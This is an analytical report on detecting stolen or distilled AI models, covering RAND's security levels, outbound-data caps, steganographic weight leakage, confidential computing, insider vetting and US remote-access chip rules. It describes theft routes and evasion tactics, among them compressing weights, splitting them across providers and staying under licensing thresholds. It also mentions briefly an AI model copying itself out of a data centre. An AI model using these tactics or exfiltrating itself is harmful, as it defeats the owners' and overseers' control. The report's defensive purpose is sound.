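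CNAS thinks the gains from distillation are large. It argues that each gain makes the next one easier because pre-training and post-training reinforce each other. The teacher model also runs on American chips, which leaves the copier's scarce chips free for other work. CNAS adds that these are capable firms in a fiercely competitive market, and that if distillation weren't helping them, "it would be a remarkable strategic error". It quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, as saying that Chinese AI companies must end their "reliance on shortcuts". It also notes that China has few sellers of expert-written training data, which suggests that developers get such data elsewhere.

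These inferences are reasonable but indirect. Firms can keep paying for something that helps only modestly, especially when it is cheap and their competitors do it too. The same facts also fit Toner's more limited view that distillation is one aid within a larger training pipeline.

Direct measurements exist only for small models. According to CNAS, Epoch AI found in a limited study of publicly available distilled models that distillation meaningfully improved their scores on particular tests. Rawat and colleagues trained 24 students and dropped five because they had not improved. Gains varied among the rest. A small Gemma model that had received no instruction training rose from 38 to 53 per cent on a test of school mathematics after training on about 1,000 answers from GPT-OSS-120B. A small Llama model that had already received instruction training went from 76.6 to about 77 per cent on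 the same test after learning from a larger Llama. These results do not show how much the models would have improved with the same number of good solutions from human experts, which is the comparison a firm needs when deciding whether to distil.

CNAS concedes that nobody can yet isolate how much leading models gain from distillation. Outsiders can't run the obvious experiment, which is to train the same model with and without the distilled data, and Epoch AI projects that it will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question either. Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and programming and lag further behind on abstract puzzles. This pattern would appear if they had distilled the skills that are easiest to extract, but also if firms with limited money had concentrated on the skills customers pay for.

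CNAS therefore recommends more controlled experiments at different model sizes. These experiments would be most informative if each included a second student trained on the same number of solutions from another source, such as human experts or the student's own successful attempts. CNAS expects the results would not carry over perfectly to the largest models, or to newer methods in which the teacher grades answers instead of writing them.

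## Signs of weight theft inside secure data centres

A thief who takes the weights may leave no trace in the provider's usage records, and outsiders can't test a model that the thief keeps private. Investigators then have to look for evidence in the building and on the computers that held the weights. Besides login records and outgoing traffic, this might include an unexplained copy of the weights, a tampered-with device, or an employee behaving strangely.

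### Where the weights are and who can reach them

Most work on the subject starts from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024). It is based largely on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 who worked at leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security. RAND considers five places where a company may have to protect weights: the machines that train the model, the research systems on which staff fine-tune it, the servers that run it for the company's own use, the servers that run it for the public, and the machines of outside organisations that run it on their own premises. Some of these machines may belong to a compute provider, which has its own records. The public servers are the hardest to protect because they hold the weights and need an internet connection.

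Few jobs require anyone to read the whole file of model weights. Engineers can usually work with the model through software that doesn't expose the weights, and RAND recommends making this the only means of access. The restriction makes copying harder and also helps security staff detect theft. If researchers routinely copy the weights to new machines for experiments, a theft looks like normal work. Once all normal work goes through the restricted software, any other program that reads the whole file is suspicious.

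Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. The number also affects detection. Suppose each person with access innocently sets off one alarm a year. With 1,000 people, the security team would get nearly three false alarms a day and probably learn to ignore them, whereas with 20 people it would get one every two or three weeks and could investigate each properly.

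### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

RAND groups 38 routes to the weights into nine categories. It doesn't list the traces these attacks leave, so the last column is an inference from how each kind of attack works.

| Group | Routes | Example | Likely trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Attacking software that lacks the latest fixes | A program that nobody approved |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee out of a password | A login from an odd place or at an odd time |
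| Undermining the access control system | 4 | A hidden flaw in the login software | Access that matches no recorded permission |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | A forgotten, poorly protected copy | Weights on a machine that shouldn't have them |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Tampering with machine-learning software | Altered software, or unusual queries |
| Access to isolated data or networks | 3 | Picking up signals that equipment emits | Often none |
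| Physical access | 7 | A planted device, or an armed break-in | Door records, alarms, the device itself |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromised equipment from a vendor | Parts or code that differ from the approved version |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion, planting a job candidate | Odd behaviour, or odd use of legitimate access |

Eavesdroppers and bribed employees are especially hard to detect. An eavesdropper outside the building can pick up stray signals without changing anything inside, so no log will record the theft, though shielding can prevent it. A bribed employee leaves log entries, but they show an authorised person using an authorised account.

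A theft usually combines several routes. An intruder might steal a password, use it to gain wider permissions, find a neglected copy of the weights and send it out, and each step is another chance to detect the intrusion. But an intruder with enough control over a computer can also change its logs. RAND therefore recommends that companies defending against capable states protect their monitoring logs in hardware, where an attacker can't rewrite them with software alone.

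### Five levels of security

RAND sorts attackers into five classes, from weakest to strongest, and defines a security level (SL) for each. A company reaches a level when its defences would probably defeat that class of attacker. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures that help detection |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A log of access to sensitive files |
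| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Logs of every sensitive interaction, and tracking of every copy of the weights |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Automatic alerts for unusual activity, decoys that only an intruder would touch, an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, protected logs, confidential computing, staged theft attempts |
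| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | An isolated network, supervised access for everyone, rigorous inspection of devices |

RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. It assumes that a strong attacker will already know how to get past some of them.

The levels help companies and governments discuss the same threat, but they rest on expert judgement, and nobody has measured how well they work in practice. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. Opinions on the top levels ranged from the claim that SL3 would be enough against everyone to the claim that no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

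In the May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) described a group of about 40 people who wanted to make SL5 available to American laboratories within three years. The first result is a draft from March 2026, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It is designed for defence against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The draft covers only the measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and aims to let a company switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, by 2028 or 2029.

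The design centres on the weight enclave, an isolated network in a single building that contains every machine with direct access to the weights. The enclave runs only software that the company has tested and signed. Staff do their other work on a larger surrounding network, which has no connection to the outside world. The design is meant for developing a model and using it internally, so it doesn't solve the problem of protecting the weights of a model offered to the public.

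The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that current best practice does not reach SL5 and, without a change of course, probably won't before AI systems can automate AI research. It doesn't rate individual companies. The most detailed recent account of one company's security is The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, in which five people familiar with the matter said that staff had complained about lax controls since before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see technical details of many of its projects. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security, and one of the newspaper's sources said that a senior executive moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August. None of this shows how well OpenAI protects its model weights, because a company can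 restrict access to weights more tightly than access to code.

### Metering the way out

The size of the weights file makes it slow to steal, which gives the defender an advantage that a bank protecting card numbers doesn't have. A 4-terabyte file takes about 53 minutes to send over an unrestricted link that carries 10 gigabits a second. If the company allows only 100 gigabytes of outgoing data a day, sending the same file takes 40 days.

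The extra time helps only if someone is monitoring for theft. If the monitors have a fixed chance of noticing the theft on any given day, the chance that the thief finishes unnoticed is the chance of escaping notice for one day, raised to the power of the number of days the theft lasts.

| Daily chance of detection | Thief finishes unnoticed in 53 minutes | Thief finishes unnoticed in 40 days |
|---|---|---|
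| 1% | 99.96% | 67% |
| 5% | 99.8% | 13% |
| 10% | 99.6% | 1.5% |

Even fairly poor monitoring is effective over 40 days. The calculation somewhat overstates the chance of detection because it treats each day as a separate chance to catch the theft. A monitor that misses the theft on the first day because it is on the wrong cable will also miss it on the fortieth. Compression also shortens the theft. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) models a scenario in which it cuts the time from months to days. A company should therefore set its cap well below what the size of the original file suggests.

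Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the cap, so that it holds even when an undetected intruder controls the computers behind it. A cap also makes the company count its outgoing data, so after a few months it knows how much it normally sends in a day. A thief who uses the whole allowance will then show up in the totals, while one who stays within the normal daily variation will take far longer. At 5 gigabytes a day, copying out the 4-terabyte file would take more than two years.

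The method works only if the model is much larger than the output that legitimately has to leave, which is usually true for text. At about four bytes per token, 100 gigabytes is 25 billion tokens. A service that sends images or video to millions of people would exceed such a cap immediately, so the company would need other controls. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to send less data out, such as removing a model's reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave, or moving machines that need a lot of data inside. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted drives. The researchers admit that this could rule out training one model across several distant sites, which some companies may want to do.

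RAND found its experts in "heated debate" over such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and barely disruptive, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. They may have had different systems in mind, because a cap that would barely affect a research enclave could severely disrupt a public video service.

A cap also doesn't protect small secrets. Toner points out that a valuable insight into how to train a model may fit in a single sentence, which an engineer can memorise. A meter on the cable doesn't detect someone who walks out with a hard disk either, so the SL5 draft also requires interlocking doors and two authorised people in the room at all times.

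### Data hidden in ordinary answers

A server that answers the public has to send data out, so an intruder who controls it could hide pieces of the weights in its answers. Hiding data inside harmless data is called steganography. A meter on outgoing traffic would not distinguish these answers from ordinary ones.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking whether answers are the ones the model would have given. A language model normally uses random numbers to choose each word. If the company keeps the prompt and the seed used to generate those numbers, a separate trusted machine can repeat the calculation and compare the results. Even untampered answers don't always match perfectly, because chips round numbers slightly differently, so the check has to tolerate a few small differences. A thief can hide data only within that tolerance. Such a check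 forces the thief to either risk detection or slow down so much that the theft may no longer be worthwhile.

A monitor with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate per answer is almost certain to raise a false alarm within the first thousand answers. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) addresses this with an e-process, which works like a gambler who starts with one coin and bets on each answer that the server is leaking weights. If the server isn't leaking them, the odds never favour him, so his chance of ever holding 100 coins is at most 1 per cent, however long he plays. A company that sets the alarm to go off at 100 coins can therefore check every answer for years with at most a 1 per cent chance of ever raising a false alarm.

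In tests on four models, the method quickly caught every simulated leak in which the thief didn't know the seed. Leaks by a thief who did know it were harder to catch, and some that carried only a few hundredths of a bit per token were still undetected after 250 answers. The method protects weights much better than it protects passwords and keys. At 0.03 bits per token, a thief would need about a million billion tokens to leak a 4-terabyte file of weights, but fewer than 9,000 to leak a 256-bit encryption key.

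### Chips that report what they are running

Encryption protects a stored file, but a chip has to decrypt the weights before it can use them. Confidential computing is hardware protection that keeps data and weights unreadable to the machine's operator while they are in use. It depends on attestation, a signed statement from hardware about which software, and sometimes which model, it is running. In the arrangement that Thiergart and colleagues describe, the two work together roughly like this:

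1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, where the rest of the computer cannot read it.
2. When the chip starts, it records which software it has loaded and signs that record with the key.
3. The system that holds the weights checks the signature and the software, and sends the encrypted weights only if both are in order.
4. The chip decrypts the weights inside its own protected memory, and encrypts any data again before the rest of the computer can read it.

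An intruder who controls the surrounding computer then sees only encrypted data. The same steps also produce evidence. A failed check in step 3 triggers an alarm that identifies the machine, and the successful checks provide a list of every chip that has received the weights. The company can then investigate any machine on the list that nobody can explain.

RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the next big step, although it was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024. Gaps remain in 2026. In Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory protection and code checking still depend on the computer's main processor, whereas the SL5 draft calls for the AI chip to protect itself. Commercial makers also exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist. An attestation also doesn't prove that the approved software is harmless. An attacker may be able to combine several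 permitted operations into one that leaks data, and current products have no mechanism to prevent this.

To detect physical attacks, Thiergart and colleagues want chips that detect tampering and may erase their secrets in response. They also want companies to test a sample of new chips before accepting them, and to examine critical parts periodically with X-rays and electrical tests. These measures work poorly against changes made in the factory, because a hidden flaw in the chip's design can bypass every protection built on top of it. Chips take years to design, so a company that wants better ones by 2029 has to negotiate with its suppliers now.

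### Watching the people with access

The SL5 draft sorts staff into five tiers by how close they can get to the weights. People in the lowest tier get basic background checks. Investigators also interview candidates for the top two tiers and verify their references. Only top-tier staff may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and any operation on the weights needs the approval of two people, at least one of them from that tier. A thief inside the company would therefore have to recruit or deceive a colleague, who might report him.

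Behaviour is weaker evidence. The US standards body NIST, whose general security rules the draft builds on, notes that some insider crimes follow visible problems at work, such as lasting resentment or conflicts with colleagues. But many ordinary resignations follow the same problems, and a skilled spy will probably not show them. NIST suggests using such signs to decide where to look more closely, and warns that searching personnel records raises serious privacy concerns. Thiergart and colleagues also count an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the data centre as an insider, though this first draft contains no measures specific to that threat.

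Employees can also notice when outsiders press them for information. According to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, OpenAI's training includes a scenario in which a friendly parent at a playground keeps asking about an employee's work and turns out to be a spy. Staff at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings.

### The known cases

No theft of a frontier model's weights in 2025 or 2026 has been publicly confirmed. The known cases mostly involve other secrets.

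| Case | What left the company | How and when it became known | Weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, Meta | A leading model of its time | Leaked online, March 2023 | Yes |
| Mistral | A model near the level of GPT-4 | Chief executive confirmed the leak, January 2024 | Yes |
| OpenAI intrusion, 2023 | Details of how OpenAI develops its technology | Press report, July 2024 | None reported |
| Linwei Ding, Google | Confidential files, many about chips, taken in 2022 and 2023 | Arrest in 2024, conviction in January 2026 | None reported |
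| Mercor | Four terabytes of data, much of it probably useful for training | Early April 2026 | None reported |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI | Allegedly recorded audio | OpenAI found the device; arrest in October 2026 | None alleged |

The two leaks of weights became known because copies were circulating, but watching for circulating copies does little to expose a state that keeps its copy secret. For the Ding, OpenAI and Mercor cases, Toner describes what the thieves took but not what gave them away. Those details would be more useful than the convictions to anyone designing a detection system. The dates show how slowly such cases surface. Ding was still taking files in the year after he began, and the public learned of the OpenAI intrusion at least six months after it happened. The Mercor breach shows that hackers can take four terabytes, the size of the file in the example above, from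 a company in the AI supply chain.

The Alfozan case is the only one of the six in which a physical object revealed the operation. Prosecutors say the OpenAI engineer hid a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. The Indian Express reports that he also used an internal AI tool to find out which executives would meet Saudi ministers. Such searches leave a log, but the newspaper does not say whether the log led anyone to him. His lawyer told Mint that the allegations were out of character and pointed out that the charge is illegal recording and does not mention trade secrets or a foreign government.

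How reassuring the lack of a confirmed theft should be is a matter of judgement. RAND notes that most intrusions by the more capable groups last for years before anyone discovers them, and several of its national security experts said that the public never hears about the vast majority of state attacks. A company that discovered a theft might also keep it quiet unless the law required a report. Jacob Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, went further than the evidence allows when he said in a podcast that he was 90 per cent sure Chinese spies were already inside both companies. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports no evidence for the claim beyond his experience there. He could easily be right, given how much the weights are worth, but his confidence adds little to that argument.

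### What a government could add on site

The most distinctive help a government could give a company is a warning that someone plans to steal its model weights. An intelligence service may learn of the plan by spying on the thief, before anything shows up in the company's logs. Such a warning would help the company choose which of its thousands of alerts to take seriously. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece, proposes giving AI developers classified and unclassified briefings like those that critical infrastructure operators already receive. It also suggests that a lead agency provide security services tailored to AI companies, as the Department of Energy does for electricity firms.

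Governments can also vet people more thoroughly than employers can. Private background checks may not catch agents whom a state has prepared carefully. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether SL5 is possible without official help, which might come through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers. Coxon wants background checks to be mandatory and suggests that hiring restrictions like those in the aerospace industry may be necessary. Such restrictions could badly hurt OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, which employ many foreign nationals, because China supplies much of the world's best AI talent. Excluding people by nationality would also not address the risk that an American in debt might steal a model.

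The NSA certifies network encryption devices to a higher standard than the commercial one in the SL5 draft, and the US government runs a Trusted Foundry programme for secure chips. Private companies generally can't get either unless they work for the government. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach the top security level, but as far as is publicly known, the US government has no such programme for private laboratories.

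Repeated red-team tests, in which friendly experts attack a system to find its weaknesses, would replace the invented daily chances of detection in the table above with measured ones. RAND already asks for staged thefts of weights at SL4. A government team with experience of real state operations could try to remove a dummy file the same size as the weights, without warning the company's monitors, and record how long they took to notice. The team would need to run many tests, because a company that caught all of 20 staged thefts could still miss about one in seven over many attempts.

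The companies have reasons to be wary of all this. Security slows research, and a researcher who left OpenAI in April wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so intense. RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that reduce productivity and collaboration. Inspectors also have access, and RAND's list of 38 routes to stealing weights includes access that the organisation itself has approved. RAND adds that weights are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets, and a company might reasonably think this applies to its own government.

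An inspector can look for signs of theft without seeing the weights, by checking the meter on the outgoing link, the list of chips that passed attestation, the record of who entered the room and the results of the last simulated theft. If the company has a hardware limit on outgoing data and protected logs, the inspector could do much of this in a day without interrupting anyone's work. Without either safeguard, the inspector would have to rely on logs that an intruder could have altered.

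## Records of computing power

A thief who leaves no trace inside the data centre still needs chips to run the stolen model, and someone who copies a model by distillation needs chips to train the copy. Advanced chips are expensive and use a lot of power, and many developers rent them from a compute provider. A government could therefore look for the chips instead of the model.

### What a compute provider can see

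A cloud provider bills by the hour for each chip, so it has to know who is paying, which chips they have rented, how many and for how long. It also measures power use and network traffic, which give some idea of what the chips are doing. In a large training run, the chips typically work in sync for weeks, with power use staying high day and night, and they exchange far more data with one another than with the outside world. A service that answers the public is busier when its users are awake and constantly exchanges small messages with the internet.

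These patterns are only a rough guide. Reinforcement learning looks like a mixture of the two, because the model generates huge numbers of attempts between updates. A customer could also run pointless calculations at night to make a service look like a training run.

These records don't identify the model. A stolen model and a lawful one of the same size and design use about the same computing power. A provider that rents out whole machines doesn't normally look at its customers' files, and if it did, it would need a fingerprint from the model's owner to recognise a stolen model.

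The customer may also be a middleman. The New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, owned by YTL. In such an arrangement, the data centre's owner might have only the middleman's name in its records.

### The November 2026 rule

In November 2026, the US government began to demand some of this information. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule on remote access to advanced chips on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. Its main provision, section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), requires suppliers to have a licence to send advanced chips to some foreign data centres. The requirement applies if the supplier knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies with their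 headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or any of more than twenty other countries, including Russia and Iran.

The unit is "total processing performance", which is roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it counts as 15,832 units. According to *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026), exceeding the threshold takes 758 H100s or 223 of the newer B300s. The rescinded AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy more than twice the threshold each year without a licence.

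A company can't avoid the threshold by renting from several data centres that work as one, because BIS adds up the computing power at "linked data centres", even if their only link is digital. The rule also covers indirect access, such as when a customer from an unrestricted country trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

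The rule depends on customer checks. A chip supplier must get information about how the data centre screens its customers, including who owns them, and be able to show it to BIS. If the data centre refuses or can't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead. A data centre that takes on a large Chinese customer after buying its chips needs a licence of its own. Those that already had such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get one.

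Suppliers also now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Recipients with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments monthly. The public has 60 days to comment on the whole rule. The Legal 500 gives the deadline as 18 January 2027, while National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives 19 January, probably because the 18th is a federal holiday.

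### What the rule tells a government

BIS should learn from licence applications which Chinese companies rent large amounts of computing power abroad, and from whom. The monthly reports list the buyers and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, the product, the quantity and the date. Anyone who uses the rule's exemption for systems that only recommend products or content must also report the customer, the computing power provided and the checks performed.

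Such records could support other evidence of distillation. Michael Kratsios of the White House alleged in July that Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia servers in Thailand with the help of distilled American models. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* relays a report that this allegation was one reason for the rule. Rental records could confirm that Moonshot had the servers and when it used them, but could not show whose answers it trained on.

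*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes BIS's stated aim for the rule, which is to make it harder for companies from the listed countries to train advanced models. BIS didn't write the rule to find copied models, and nobody has to report which model a customer runs, where it came from or what data went into it. Someone from Canada or India who copies a model falls outside the threshold unless they work for a company from a listed country. The rule also doesn't cover computing power rented inside the United States, so a front company could run a stolen model in Virginia without the rule applying to it.

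Unlike the November rule, the AI Diffusion Rule connected chips with models. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* explains that it controlled the export of certain models and presumed that some cloud services for Chinese customers would lead to an unlawful export.

Even the narrower rule may exceed BIS's powers. The bureau used to advise that its regulations did not cover renting out computing power, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. It now says that a 2023 rule already required a licence where a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had pushed for a new law, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed one.

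That bill would let BIS license remote access to controlled chips and penalise violations. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026), but it had not become law by early December. Congress may instead give BIS similar powers through the AI Overwatch Act. The White House added provisions on overseas data centres to that bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). By 3 December, congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence package, according to Eastland's sources in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the package.

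### Why a stolen model is harder to notice than a training run

A 4-terabyte model fits on 50 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. Together these chips count as about 0.8 million units, or 7 per cent of the threshold. A thief could run fifteen copies on 750 chips and still be just below the threshold. Each copy would need some extra memory for the text it is processing, but the thief could also compress the weights to save memory.

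The threshold also measures the wrong thing for this purpose, because it counts how fast chips calculate, while whether a model fits on them depends on their memory. The H200 counts the same as the H100 toward the threshold but has more memory, at 141 gigabytes, so 29 H200s would hold the same model.

Training can require far more chips. The table compares the two for H100s, assuming that the chips reach 40 per cent of their peak speed and that the student is a mixture of experts that uses 50 billion of its trillion weights for each token. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per token for each weight used.

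| Task | H100s needed | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a 4-terabyte model compressed to a quarter of its size | 13 | 2% |
| Hold the same model uncompressed | 50 | 7% |
| Fine-tune the student on 400 billion tokens in a month | about 200 | 26% |
| Train the student from scratch on 13 trillion tokens in three months | about 1,250 | 165% |

The third row shows how this method could miss distillation. Lambert's highest estimate for the three campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February is 400 billion tokens in total. A single firm could fine-tune a large model on all of them with about a quarter of the computing power that triggers the rule. (About 120 chips would be fast enough, but the model and the extra data needed for training would not fit in their memory.) Training on distilled data exceeds the threshold when it is part of a larger project, such as pre-training a new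 model partly on text generated by the teacher, or a long programme of reinforcement learning with the teacher as grader.

A copier could still stay below the threshold by taking longer. Stretching the run in the last row from three months to six would cut the chips needed to about 630. But a firm that releases a major model every six months can't easily wait that long, and it also needs chips for experiments and failed runs.

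Splitting the work is another way to avoid notice, and it suits a thief better than a developer. Chips that train one model together have to exchange data constantly, so the data centres that house them would probably count as linked, but separate copies of a finished model don't need to communicate. A thief could rent 50 chips from each of ten providers under ten names, and each provider would see a customer about the size of a university laboratory.

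Cost would not stop him either. Renting one B300 chip cost $7.19 an hour in late November. Two eight-chip servers have enough memory for the 4-terabyte model, so he could run it for about $2,800 a day.

Computing records are much better for detecting a big training run than a stolen model that few people use. They might reveal a thief who served millions of people, because that would take thousands of chips, but a state that wants the model only for its own analysts or hackers would not need that many. It could also use chips it already owns. Nvidia has said that the capacity of the chips diverted by smugglers is tiny compared with what China already has. The company has an interest in saying so, but such a state would need very little of China's existing capacity to run a stolen model.

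### When secure hardware protects the thief

Confidential computing protects a model's weights, including stolen copies, from whoever operates the machine. A thief can rent a server that supports it, check that the hardware is genuine, and send it the weights in encrypted form. The provider still knows the customer's name, the number of chips, the power they use and the amount of traffic, but can't read the weights, the questions or the answers.

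Attestation alone doesn't reveal a stolen model running under confidential computing. It was designed to assure customers that the provider hasn't tampered with the machine, and a thief has no reason to request a report that would incriminate him. Governments could forbid confidential computing on rented chips, but that would remove one of the main protections against weight theft. They would also gain fairly little, since a provider that can read a customer's memory still has to recognise what is in it.

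One proposed way around this problem is to have the hardware attest which model it runs. When the weights enter protected memory, the chip computes a hash, a short code that depends on every weight. It signs the hash and sends it to the provider or an inspector, who can compare it with the hashes of known models without seeing the weights.

This works well for a company that wants to prove it is running the model it claims to run, but it is nearly useless for finding a thief. A thief could change one weight in a trillion without noticeably affecting the model's answers, and this would produce a completely different code that matches nothing on a list of stolen models.

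A list of permitted models avoids that weakness because the chip won't run any model whose code is not on the list, including an altered copy. But the list would have to be enormous and would always be out of date. Someone would have to approve every fine-tuned model on Hugging Face before anybody could run it on a controlled chip. Training is an even bigger problem because it changes the weights at every step. The list would have to contain training programs instead of finished models, and a thief could load stolen weights into an approved program.

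A better design might run a short provenance test, such as Stemma, inside the protected memory and release only the result. The owner would still have to supply a fingerprint, and the false positive rates measured so far are too high for screening every rented server. The customer would also have to trust that the test program released nothing else.

The November rule requires none of these measures. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the attestation in Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software confirms that a chip is genuine and its configuration is unaltered. The article does not describe any check on the AI model.

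### Checking customers and locating chips

Identity checks are further along than the other proposals, because the November rule makes them practically compulsory for foreign data centres that want American chips. Katten advises data centres to screen customers' owners, ask whether customers plan to train models, and keep a running total of the computing power each group of companies uses. A government investigating a theft could ask for these records. However, the checks focus on ownership, and a fake company with a clean history and 50 chips would be hard to tell from a real one.

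Data centres also have reason to object, because they have to pay for the screening and reveal their customers to a supplier and, through it, to a foreign government. A European hospital that rents chips to analyse scans, with no connection to model theft, could still appear in records that BIS can request. China's Foreign Ministry accused Washington of interfering in its trade with other countries, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. A host country can collect some of the information itself. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports.

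Chip location checks test whether a chip is still in the country where the buyer said it would be. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the most discussed method. A trusted server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with a signed proof of its identity, and the server measures the delay. A reply within 5 milliseconds means the chip is at most 750 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. A chip that replies that quickly to a server in Singapore cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer without extracting its secret key and putting it in another device near the server.

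The Chip Security Act would require a mechanism of this kind for advanced chips sent abroad. Congressional leaders agreed to include it, along with other bills, in the defence package. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) says that the act would also accept inspections or sworn statements, but that signals from the chip are the hardest method to evade. In September, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that these signals were also the cheapest method.

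The chip industry disagreed about whether this was possible. In March its trade association called the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could do it. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install Fleet Intelligence, software that can show BIS where their chips are during an inspection.

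Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software covers more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia has not announced any penalties for refusing it, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, customers install the software themselves, and Nvidia doesn't automatically receive every customer's location data. This arrangement is reasonable for honest companies, but a smuggler would not install the software. An unexplained gap in the records might still prompt an inspection.

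A chip's location also doesn't show who uses it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended his company's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company under investigation over suspected smuggling, by saying that Nvidia had counted every one of its chips there. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. But even a perfect count would not show which customers were using the chips remotely, or for what. (Commerce put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November.)

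Foster plans to propose stricter rules next year. Infobae reports that operators would need a licence to run advanced processors, and each chip would have to verify its licence before it could connect. A government could then withhold permission from a missing chip, which the Chip Security Act does not allow. The objection about sovereignty would be much stronger, since a company in France or Brazil would need the US government's continued approval to use machines it had paid for. The rules would not affect chips made in China, and adding a licence check to many of the chips already sold seems difficult.

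### The first signs of an effect

Reuters reported on 26 November that American measures were slowing two Chinese developers, in an article carried by The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model that month but hadn't done so. One person familiar with the matter said that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, and that the new limits on computing power could delay the launch until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot, which usually releases a major model every six months, expected to take a year or more between releases if it lost all access to chips overseas.

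The Moonshot figure is a forecast, while Z.AI's delay actually happened. The rule can't explain much of that delay, because it had been in force for a week and data centres with existing Chinese customers had until February to get a licence. That seems to favour the safeguards as the cause, but the only evidence for their role is one anonymous person, who called them a partial cause. GLM-5.5 is also about four times the size of the model behind Z.AI's previous release, and developers often finish large models late for ordinary technical reasons.

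Access to chips may also have tightened before the rule. In April, the landlord of Megaspeed's Malaysian data centre ended its contract and gave the space to another company. A developer that loses rented chips trains more slowly, and one that loses access to Claude needs more chips to generate and check replacement training data. The two losses can therefore make each other worse, and a late release does not show which came first.

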